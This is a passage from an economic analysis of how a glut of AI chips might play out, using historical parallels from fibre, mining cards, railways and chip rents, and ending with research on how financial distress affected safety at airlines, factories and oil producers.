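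The fibre came into use gradually. In 2006 TeleGeography declared the bandwidth glut over, although undersea operators expected to have lit only about 14 percent of their potential capacity by the end of that year, according to Lightwave's *Growing pains* (2006). *Bandwidth Glut Almost Over?* reports that growth in home broadband was driving the new demand. In another forecast, TeleGeography expected the overbuilt Atlantic cables to fill up by 2014, according to Computerwoche's *Trans-Atlantic Internet cables may be filled by 2014*.

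In 2023 Odlyzko had the impression, from talking to people in the industry, that owners never used much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre came on the market. In at least some cases, they did use the empty conduit beside it. Companies had often laid four conduits and filled only one, so they could later pull new fibre through the other three without digging again. A data centre whose building and grid connection outlast its chips would be a similar case.

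### Mining cards

Cryptocurrency miners created two gluts of chips much closer to the AI industry. They earned coins by running calculations on graphics cards, so a fall in coin prices could make thousands of cards unprofitable at once, as happened in 2018 and 2022. In September 2022, Ethereum, the main currency mined with graphics cards, also switched to a system that needs no mining, and miners sold many of their cards.

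Gamers were the natural buyers of used mining cards, which had much less value for training large AI models. Many had only about eight gigabytes of memory, while training a model with 20 billion parameters by the usual method requires about 320 gigabytes just for the parameters and the related numbers that training updates. That would take at least 40 such cards, which would have to exchange data constantly. But mining needs almost no communication between cards, so miners often used connectors that carried a gigabyte a second or less.

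The best-known link between cryptocurrency mining and AI is CoreWeave. Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on big cloud* describes the company's origins in the mining boom, and its founders later moved to renting out computing. In January 2021 CoreWeave promised chips to EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. The result was GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI (2022) described as the largest publicly accessible model of its type that it knew of.

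CoreWeave trained GPT-NeoX-20B on A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, rather than on old mining cards (CoreWeave, 2022). EleutherAI complained of shipping delays caused by a chip shortage. The training took 96 A100s about three months. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. For 20 billion parameters and 470 billion tokens, that gives about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier.

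Mining gave a company experience in running graphics chips, and that company helped make a fairly capable model available to more people. This did not advance the frontier of AI, but EleutherAI hoped that researchers would use the model for AI safety work.

OpenAI trained the model underlying ChatGPT on Microsoft's data-centre chips and finished in early 2022, before the second wave of cheap graphics cards. Those cards therefore played no part in its training, although ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than three months after Ethereum stopped mining. They may have helped hobbyists who wanted to run image generators at home, since Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was small enough for many of these cards.

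### Idle data centres in China

Chinese local governments and companies rushed to build AI data centres after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported that July that centres were running at about 20 to 30 percent of capacity. The monthly rent for an eight-chip H100 server fell from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from roughly $4.30 to $1.80 per GPU-hour.

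Many of the centres were in western provinces, where electricity is cheap but most customers are far away. Some investors had cared more about subsidies or land than about computing. The sites also used different makes of chip with incompatible software, so a developer could not easily combine them for a large training run. In response, the government planned a national network to sell the spare capacity.

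There is no good evidence that this glut's idle centres produced any frontier model, including R1, the reasoning model with which the Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The lab belongs to an investment fund that had begun buying chips years earlier. DeepSeek valued the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train V3 at $2 each, or about $5.6 million. At $8 each, they would have cost about $22 million, which a well-funded lab could also have paid. R1 increased demand for chips to run models, and some of that demand may have reached idle centres.

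### The fall and recovery of H100 rents

The H100's rental price is a more direct comparison. During the 2023 shortage, some cloud companies charged about $8 an hour for one H100. By 2025 many charged about $2. Rents rose again in 2026 and were $2.95 in late November.

Even after a 75 percent fall, the $2 price would still cover the $1.40 full cost of the illustrative $35,000 chip. For most of the market, the fall probably meant that a shortage had ended and newer chips were arriving, not that there was a glut.

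Smaller developers gained the most, since many of them rented by the hour. But the price hardly mattered for some very small experiments. In early 2025 a team led by researchers at Stanford trained s1, a small reasoning model, in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Those roughly seven GPU-hours would have cost $14 at the low price and $55 at the high one. The team started from a free Chinese model and trained it on 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model. The team was drawing on a capability overhang, and it needed the examples more than anything else.

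AI progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 while H100s were getting cheaper, so this episode comes closest to passing the test. But reinforcement learning for reasoning explains the improvement better. OpenAI, which introduced it in September 2024, got its compute through a large long-term arrangement with Microsoft and did not depend on hourly rentals. Cheaper chips may have let other labs copy the method sooner.

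The recovery in 2026 also seems to have come from new demand. Chip use and rents rose together in the first half of the year. If low prices had drawn people into using spare chips, use would have risen while rents were falling. The rise in both suggests that customers had found more valuable things to do with the chips, and AI agents that work for hours on software are a likely reason.

### Where the comparisons break down

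AI chips depend much less on new infrastructure and services than fibre did. A household could not use a long-distance cable until someone connected its street and created a service worth using. A chip in a working data centre can serve people who already have phones and fast connections, and developers already know many ways to use it. A lab can also use thousands of chips for its own experiments without finding new customers. Nobody in 2002 could have put a hundred times the bandwidth between Los Angeles and New York to similar use. The fibre record is therefore a better guide to how fast businesses and households would take up cheap AI than to how fast a lab would take up cheap research compute.

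The size of a surplus also affects how long it lasts. If fibre capacity and demand had matched at the end of 1997, demand growing 54 percent a year would have taken about 11 years to absorb a 125-fold excess. If 30 percent of installed chips were idle, demand growing 30 percent a year would absorb them in only 16 months, provided nobody installed more. Builders would find it hard to create a chip surplus as large as the fibre glut, because each extra chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, while extra strands in an open trench cost very little.

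Chips, however, become outdated much sooner than fibre. Google could leave a strand of fibre unused for years and still use it later, and glass in a sealed cable lasts for decades. A chip left idle for five years will be too outdated for frontier research, so a surplus can speed up that research only if a developer with money, staff and enough electricity takes the chips well before then.

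## Who ends up with the chips

A data centre can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt. Lenders, courts and bidders then decide who owns the chips, and the result depends heavily on who still has cash.

### From a missed payment to a sale

Borrowers usually run into trouble before they miss a payment. Many loan agreements require the borrower to keep its income above a set multiple of its debt payments. If it falls short, the lenders can hold back cash or demand immediate repayment. They often agree to new terms instead, because a forced sale could cost them more.

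If the two sides cannot agree, an American company usually files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11. The filing stops creditors from seizing assets while the company continues to operate. With the court's approval, the company can keep profitable contracts and reject unprofitable ones, such as an expensive building lease. The creditors may then exchange their claims for shares in the company, or the company may sell its assets at a court-supervised auction.

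At such an auction, lenders with a claim on the chips can bid with the debt that the company owes them. Suppose a company owes $700 million on chips that, together with their rental contract, are now worth $500 million to the lenders. The lenders can bid up to $700 million without paying any cash. If a buyer who can make better use of the chips offers $550 million, the lenders would gain by accepting. If nobody offers more than $500 million, the lenders can take the chips and hire a company to run them.

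Chips may keep the same users even if their owner fails. If CoreWeave failed while Microsoft was still paying for its chips, the secured lenders would want that contract to continue under a new operator. Chips go to new users mainly when a contract ends or the customer is also in financial trouble.

Large bankruptcies can also take a long time. WorldCom spent 21 months in Chapter 11, from July 2002 to April 2004. That is nearly half the median time a chip spends at the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 3.9 years. But a company whose main creditors agree on a plan before it files can leave Chapter 11 in a few months.

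### Why the best buyers may have no money

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) why specialised assets sell cheaply in a slump. The firms that could use them best are in the seller's industry, so the slump has usually left them short of cash too. Outsiders have cash, but they must hire people to run the assets, and they worry about overpaying for something they don't understand. The assets therefore go to outsiders for less than they would be worth to a healthy firm in the industry.

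Todd Pulvino tested this idea on used aircraft in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998). When the airline industry was depressed, airlines that were short of money sold their planes for about 14 percent less than the average market price. He found no such discount when the industry was booming.

The discount on AI chips could be larger. In the earlier example of a chip with three years of use left and an expected rent of $1.50 an hour, an experienced neocloud that rents it out 80 percent of the time earns about $23,600 after running costs. An outsider that finds customers for only 60 percent of the hours earns about $15,800. If every experienced neocloud has run out of cash, the price can fall to what the chip would earn for the outsider, a third less than it would earn for an experienced neocloud.

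Hyperscalers are a partial exception to the theory, because they know how to run chips and have profits from other businesses. One of them could outbid the outsider by a few dollars and keep most of the $7,900 difference. Companies like Amazon and Microsoft are therefore the most likely buyers of large sites with a working power supply. However, Alphabet and Meta already spend more than their operations bring in, and a hyperscaler with idle chips has little reason to buy more. Shleifer and Vishny also noted that competition authorities may block the buyer who could use the assets best.

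The outsiders would probably include private equity firms and governments' investment funds. Singapore's ST Telemedia was one such buyer when it bought into Global Crossing, and an Abu Dhabi fund bought some of the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold in 2024. Such owners mostly want rental income, so they would rent their chips to whoever paid most. A frontier lab with money could then use the chips without buying any.

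### How long the railways took to consolidate

Britain's railway network grew from about 2,000 miles at the end of 1843 to about 6,000 at the end of 1850. In 1846 Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line, but companies never built about a third of it. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850.

Some of the largest mergers came before most of that fall. The Midland Railway was formed in 1844 from three companies, two of which had spent about four years cutting fares to win traffic to London. Three other companies formed the London and North Western Railway in 1846, when much of the new mileage was planned but not yet built. The North Eastern Railway is a better example of overbuilding that led to a merger. A new line that opened in 1852 set off a price war in the north-east of England, and by July 1854 the rivals had combined into a company with about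 700 miles of railway.

Railway companies also ended price wars without merging. In 1851 William Gladstone, later prime minister, arbitrated between three companies and divided among them the receipts from traffic between London and several northern towns. Parliament was wary of monopoly and discouraged the largest mergers proposed in the early 1850s. About 120 companies were left when a 1921 law combined them into four.

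American railways took longer to consolidate. The network doubled from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1873. A financial panic that began that year bankrupted 89 of the country's 364 railways, and courts appointed receivers to keep the trains running. As with fibre, bankrupt companies could undercut solvent ones, so the bankruptcies did little to reduce competition. In 1874 the main lines between Chicago and the east coast began a price war that lasted, with some truces, until they agreed to share traffic in 1877. Price wars broke out again in 1881 and 1884.

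Meanwhile, companies kept building. The network had more than 170,000 miles by 1893, when another panic struck. By June 1894, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission, receivers were running 192 railways with about 41,000 miles of line, nearly a quarter of the total. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan then reorganised many of them, reducing their fixed interest payments and bringing former rivals under common control. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's mileage.

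Railroad overbuilding in America ended in concentration, but this took 33 years from the panic of 1873 and 13 from the panic of 1893. The law also contributed, because Congress banned traffic-sharing agreements in 1887 and the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that antitrust law covered agreements on rates. Mergers were then the surest way for railroads to stop price cutting.

A three-year price war would do far more damage to owners of AI chips than such wars did to railways, because a chip bought in 2026 will probably be of little use for frontier training by 2031. A good railway route from 1870 was still worth owning in 1900. If chip owners consolidated as slowly as the railways did, most of the surplus chips would be obsolete by the end, and the buyers would mainly be acquiring sites, grid connections and customers.

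### Cheaper compute and the gap between developers

AI progress depends more on who can afford to use the chips than on who owns them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Many more people could then afford to train one, but anyone with $1,000 to spend could train a better one.

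They apply this to three groups: large investors in compute, companies with smaller budgets, and individuals or academics. Large investors reach a new capability first, and the other groups follow as costs fall. By the time the others catch up, the large investors may already have the next capability. In this account, costs fall because chips and algorithms improve, but lower rental prices for chips also let a dollar buy more compute.

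The leaders' advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits. But where customers only want the best, as in financial trading, a small lead can be worth a lot.

Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that each developer's budget stays constant, which it wouldn't in a bust. If rents fall by a factor f and a developer keeps a share b of its budget, its compute changes by a factor of

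f × b.

After a fivefold fall in rents, a developer that keeps 20 percent of its budget can rent as much compute as before.

A collapse in rents therefore tends to concentrate compute among those who still have money. In the earlier example, rents fell to a fifth while the number of chips in use rose by only 43 percent. A lab that kept its whole budget would have multiplied its share of the compute in use by 3.5 (5 divided by 1.43), for instance from 10 percent to 35 percent.

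Even a growing lead in compute may bring a shrinking lead in capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that "meek" models, those with small budgets, will approach the performance of the best. They start from a standard estimate of how a model's loss L falls as its training compute C grows:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each doubling of compute reduces it by less than the one before. In one comparison, one developer always spends $1,000, while another starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). On these figures, the gap between their losses widens for about 3.3 years, reaching 0.20, and then narrows to 0.09 by the tenth year.

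The same equation gives a rough idea of how a bust would change the gap between labs. Suppose a leading lab has ten times as much compute as a rival, and the price of renting compute falls fivefold. If both keep their budgets, each gets five times as much compute, and the gap between their models' losses shrinks by 22 percent. If the leader keeps its budget but the rival loses 80 percent of its own, only the leader's compute grows, and the gap widens by 51 percent.

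The evidence that models are converging is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models at any price. But when they used parameter count as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. Their argument also assumes that every developer has the same algorithms, but leading companies may keep their improvements to themselves, as Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. The equation describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for reinforcement learning or for training on data that models produce.

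Their case is stronger for people who only want to run models. The compute needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, so someone who can afford to run a model five times as large benefits from about 25 times as much training compute. A fivefold fall in rents could make that possible, if somebody has trained such a model and made it available.

When rivals are short of cash, the performance effect should outweigh the access effect among developers competing at the frontier. The access effect should matter more among people who run or adapt existing models, and it would also help universities, government laboratories and profitable companies whose budgets don't depend on AI investors.

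### Colossus 1 and the sale of struggling labs

Compute can also move from a weaker lab to a stronger one without a bankruptcy. The largest well-documented case is Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre in Memphis that was hard to use for training SpaceX's own models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In early May 2026 Anthropic announced it would take all the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts. By June the deal also included part of a newer site, for a total of about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, at a rate of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which SpaceX expected to do in December.

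SpaceX's filing described the deal as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). Constantin reported that SpaceX did not have surplus capacity and rented the site out because of its technical problems. The price supports Constantin's account, since the June terms work out to about $5.27 per GPU-hour, more than twice the $2.16 full cost calculated earlier for a newer chip. SpaceX may have had idle chips, but another lab would pay well for them, so this was not an overbuild.

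High rents give a lab that is behind a good reason to rent out its chips. Udinmwen reports that Musk has sidelined projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine and warned SpaceX's engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs. A glut would weaken the incentive to rent out chips. If rents fell to $1 per GPU-hour, SpaceX would give up much less income by using the chips for its own models. Labs that own their chips might then train more models of their own, which would work against concentration.

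SpaceX also rents to other developers. Google pays it $920 million a month, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029. If those terms have not changed, Anthropic will soon account for about three quarters of the three companies' combined payments and Reflection for less than 4 percent. A small developer can rent frontier chips in this market, but the richest lab gets 20 times as much compute.

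From early 2027, Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, which would let it benefit quickly from a glut. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips because compute was scarce. If it no longer could, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX cut the rent. Halving the rent would save Anthropic about $1.55 billion a month. SpaceX can use the same clause to demand more rent while chips remain scarce. Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

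When a lab cannot afford to keep training its own models, buyers have often wanted its researchers more than the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Nine months earlier, Inflection had raised $1.3 billion and announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s. In June 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Adept, a startup that said it would otherwise have had to devote significant attention to raising money for its models.

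Google made a similar deal with the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024. None of these deals was a bankruptcy sale. Character.AI later went bankrupt, however, and announced in December 2026 that a buyer had won its platform at auction. Cheaper compute would remove one reason for such deals, because a small lab's money would last longer. But a lab that cannot raise money still has to pay its researchers, and a hyperscaler can hire them without taking on the lab's debts or its contracts for expensive chips.

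### Why a crash might help China

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit from an American crash. American AI companies short of money might raise prices, lay off staff and turn to military contracts. Cheaper Chinese models would then win much of the market in developing countries, and switching would become harder as those countries built the models into more of their infrastructure. A loss of investor confidence would affect China less, because its AI industry draws on state money and subsidies as well as private capital.

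Chatham House wrote in December 2025 that language models were reaching a performance plateau, but the models' rapid progress in 2026 has contradicted this. The argument about market share does not depend on a plateau, because too much debt could still cause a crash. But it applies better to a credit squeeze than to a glut of chips. If chip rents collapsed, American companies could serve customers in poorer countries cheaply too. Freely downloadable Chinese models would also become cheaper to run on anyone's chips, including American ones, so China could gain users abroad without gaining much compute for training.

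Chatham House also expected that the United States might respond to a crash with new export controls. The United States introduced some in November 2026, before any general crash. The Commerce Department's new rule covers remote access, in which a company uses chips in another country over the internet. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

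Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. This exemption largely determines who can take over the affected data centres. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that about 32 percent of operating capacity in the four Asian countries has links to China. The two largest operators with such links lose their main tenants and cannot use the exemption. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators, and all of these firms are considering sales.

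The region's data centres are now in much the same position that Shleifer and Vishny described. The operators best placed to buy a neighbour's chips often depend on the same Chinese customers, and lenders have become cautious. Even before the rule came out, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for future Malaysian data centres were on hold (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Lenders increasingly want to see an American export licence before they release money for chips (The News International, *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres*, 2026). American hyperscalers, by contrast, have both cash and the exemption.

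According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Dell and Supermicro have also reportedly told customers in the region that they cannot ship servers already on order. Undelivered servers are the easiest to redirect to the United States. Installed chips may stay where they are, because an American company could take them over along with the space and power supply.

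Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, by SemiAnalysis's count, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is modest by the industry's standards, about what Anthropic will pay SpaceX in four months at the full rate. Redirected chips could hold down rents in the United States for a while, but they could hardly create a glut on their own.

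The loss matters more to Chinese developers. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign compute makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026. About two thirds of that rented compute comes from Southeast Asia, so roughly 15 percent of China's total is at risk. Huawei's and Cambricon's chips, which perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100, cannot quickly replace the lost compute.

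If the rule holds, Chinese developers could not rent American chips in Asia during a bust, however low the price fell. Smuggling could weaken the rule, since Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already ended up in China. They also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Unless the US government closes that route, some of the chips that leave Southeast Asia for the American market could serve Chinese developers again.

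## What financial distress did to safety in other industries

A bust would leave many AI companies short of money, and their managers would have to decide what to cut. The AI industry has not yet been through a general bust, but economists have studied safety at airlines, factories, oil producers and nuclear plants. Some of these were heavily indebted, and others had owners with little to lose from an accident.

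### How debt changes the owners' choice

In a hypothetical example, a chemical company owes its lenders $100 million, due in a year. The company will be worth $150 million after a good year and $60 million after a bad one, and the two are equally likely. There is also a 20 percent chance of an accident that would destroy $50 million of equipment. A $6 million safety upgrade would prevent the accident.

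Without debt, the owners would pay for the upgrade, because it saves them an expected $10 million. With the debt, the possible outcomes of doing without the upgrade are these:

| Outcome | Chance | Company's value | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year, no accident | 40% | $150m | $100m | $50m |
| Good year, accident | 10% | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| Bad year, no accident | 40% | $60m | $60m | $0 |
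| Bad year, accident | 10% | $10m | $10m | $0 |

An accident costs the owners money only in a good year, because in a bad year they have already lost everything and the lenders bear the cost. The upgrade is therefore worth $5 million to the owners and $5 million to the lenders. The owners refuse it because they would have to pay the whole $6 million themselves.

Stewart Myers described this problem in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). Economists call it debt overhang, a term unrelated to compute overhang. The lenders could solve it by contributing $2 million, which would leave both sides better off. A single bank might do that, but thousands of bondholders would each prefer that the others pay.

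Debt can also make owners want to gamble, as Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Setting the accident aside, suppose the company can rush out a new product without finishing its tests. There is an even chance that the product works and the company is worth $190 million, or that it fails and the company is worth nothing. The gamble lowers the company's expected value from $105 million to $95 million, but it raises the owners' expected share from $25 million to $45 million because most of the loss falls on the lenders.

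Suppose the accident would also do $500 million of harm to the neighbours, and a court would order the company to pay for it. Preventing the accident is then worth $110 million to everyone together, but still only $5 million to the indebted owners, because the accident already wipes out their stake and the court cannot take more than the company has. Even if the company had no debt, its owners would spend too little. They would lose the whole company, worth $105 million on average, so they would pay at most $21 million to remove a 20 percent risk of losing it. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses this problem, which can affect healthy companies too if the harm they might do is larger than their assets.

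A company may also cut safety spending because it has run out of cash and cannot borrow more. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) explain in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that this spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are rare enough that managers struggle to show investors what it achieved.

However, a company that depends on its customers' trust may protect safety in order to survive. Suppose that if the chemical company skips the upgrade, there is a 25 percent chance that customers find out and leave, reducing the company's value by $30 million. The owners would bear that loss in a good year without an accident. Avoiding it adds $3 million to what the upgrade is worth to them (40 percent × 25 percent × $30 million), for a total of $8 million, so they now pay for it.

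But customers' trust is worth protecting only if the company has a future. If the chance of a good year falls from 50 to 20 percent, the upgrade is worth $3.2 million to the owners, and they refuse again. On this argument, a company in mild trouble might look after safety, but one close to failure would not.

### Airlines

Devra Golbe looked for a link between profits and safety in a 1983 study of American railways and a 1986 study of airlines. The early airline studies, including Golbe's, found little correlation, but accidents are so rare that studies with such small samples could easily have missed a link.

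Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used a larger sample of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. In the model, the expected number of accidents at an airline in a given year is

departures × e^(β × m + other factors),

where m is the airline's operating margin in the previous year, meaning its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The other factors include the length of its flights, its experience and the year. Rose estimated β at about −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, one standard deviation in the sample, would have 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

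Using the previous year's margin helps rule out the possibility that accidents caused the low profits. Bad management could still have caused both the low profits and the accidents, so Rose also compared each airline with its own average over the years. The estimated effect became larger and more precise. In the basic model, the estimate is only 1.8 times its standard error, so there is some chance that it is a fluke.

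The link between profits and accidents was strongest at the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher profits went with more reports at the largest. Airlines report incidents themselves, and careful airlines may report more of them, so the accident figures are more reliable.

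In a later study, Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, analysed 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident.

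Employers in other industries show a similar pattern. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes a study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel that compared injury rates at American workplaces. Companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than those that beat the forecasts comfortably or missed them completely. A manager who is about to narrowly miss a target can reach it by postponing some maintenance or training, which wouldn't help if the shortfall were large.

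Rose's model could not have detected this pattern, because it allows profits to affect safety in only one direction. Madsen's result is therefore a reason to doubt that safety keeps getting worse as losses grow. It does not show that severe distress is harmless, since an airline can fall far short of its own past profits without being near bankruptcy. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study in which Georges Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth, where debt overhang should be worst.

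Phillips and Sertsios, in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines in financial distress also let aspects of quality less critical to safety slip, as measured by mishandled baggage and punctuality. Bankruptcy affected quality differently, which makes sense because Chapter 11 protection from creditors can leave a company with more cash for its operations than it had in the months before.

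### Factories, recalls and supermarkets

Cohn and Wardlaw had far more data than the airline researchers, matching injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of their 2,251 parent companies for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5 percent higher. A workplace with 350 employees and the average injury rate has about 14 injuries a year, so a 5.6 percent increase is slightly less than one more injury a year.

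The study compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for trends in its industry and state. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries, while debt in later years did not, which suggests that the injuries were not causing the debt. However, the link between injuries and both cash holdings and cash flow disappeared once the study compared workplaces only with themselves.

Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, the United States briefly let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans were about to come due needed cash. Finally, the money available to oil companies' other businesses rose and fell with oil prices.

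In all three cases, injuries fell when companies had more cash or rose when they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15 percent of a company's assets would change injuries by 8 to 12 percent. The actual shocks were smaller, and in the tax and credit cases they changed injuries by 2 to 3 percent.

Each case has a weakness, so the agreement between the three is more convincing than any one of them. Companies with loans coming due in 2008 differed from the comparison companies, and their injury rates were already following a different trend. The oil case covers only 19 companies. In the tax case, the estimate stayed the same size when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry, but was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models.

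Companies seem to cut safety spending even when doing so loses them money later. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was 6.1 percent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, and they estimated that each extra injury cost the company about $99,000. Poor management could explain part of this link, since it can both lower a company's value and lead to more injuries. If injuries do reduce a company's value, though, many safety cuts lose more money later than they save this year.

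Lenders who gain influence over a company don't necessarily correct this. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse for ordinary employees after companies broke the conditions of their loans, and attributed the decline to lenders' pressure to cut costs. In the chemical company example, the lenders would gain only $5 million from the upgrade, so they would not pay $6 million for it either. They also gain little from preventing an injury if the worker bears most of the cost.

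A 2003 study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the sample was small and that the study did not compare each company with itself over time. They also suggest that both results could be right if companies short of money cut the kinds of safety spending that inspectors do not check.

Debt affects customers' safety as well. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with a lot of debt due at the start of the 2008 financial crisis also had more recalls, which makes it less likely that some other trait of indebted companies explains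 the result. The main limitation is that recalls only include defects that someone discovered and acted on, so a company that hides its defects looks safer than it is.

David Matsa's *Running on Empty?*, a study of American supermarkets, is a useful test of the argument that companies will protect their customers' trust. Matsa used the records behind the US consumer price index to see how often products were out of stock, and found that heavy debt led to more empty shelves. Shoppers notice an empty shelf at once and can easily go elsewhere, so the supermarkets apparently risked losing customers to keep up their debt payments. An empty shelf is not dangerous, though, and a chain might be more careful about selling spoiled meat.

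### Oil producers with little to lose

The clearest test of Shavell's argument comes from Texas, where thousands of small companies produce oil and gas. In the years before 2002, four fifths of producers there earned less than about $1 million a year. An unsealed old well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. If its owner has gone bankrupt or disappeared, it becomes an orphan well, and either the state pays to seal it or the neighbours live with the pollution.

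A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond or buy insurance against such costs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based the price on a company's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule first applied to them.

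*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small producers' environmental record improved substantially after the rule took effect, and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records. Companies leaving the industry had abandoned about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it. Violations of water protection rules fell by 33 percent among the smallest 80 percent of producers. The share of companies leaving the industry rose from about 10 percent to 16 percent in the year the rule took effect, and most of the increase was among the smallest companies. Many of these figures are in the paper's *Online Appendix*.

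Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. This evidence is weaker because Boomhower could only compare statewide totals before and after the law passed, and other changes at the same time could have contributed to the fall. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51 percent.

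These effects are several times larger than those at airlines and factories, but they come from a different kind of change. The law made producers pay in advance for harm whose cost they could previously have escaped through bankruptcy, without making anyone richer or less indebted. Part of the improvement also came from the worst companies closing, so the effects don't show how much any one company changed its behaviour.

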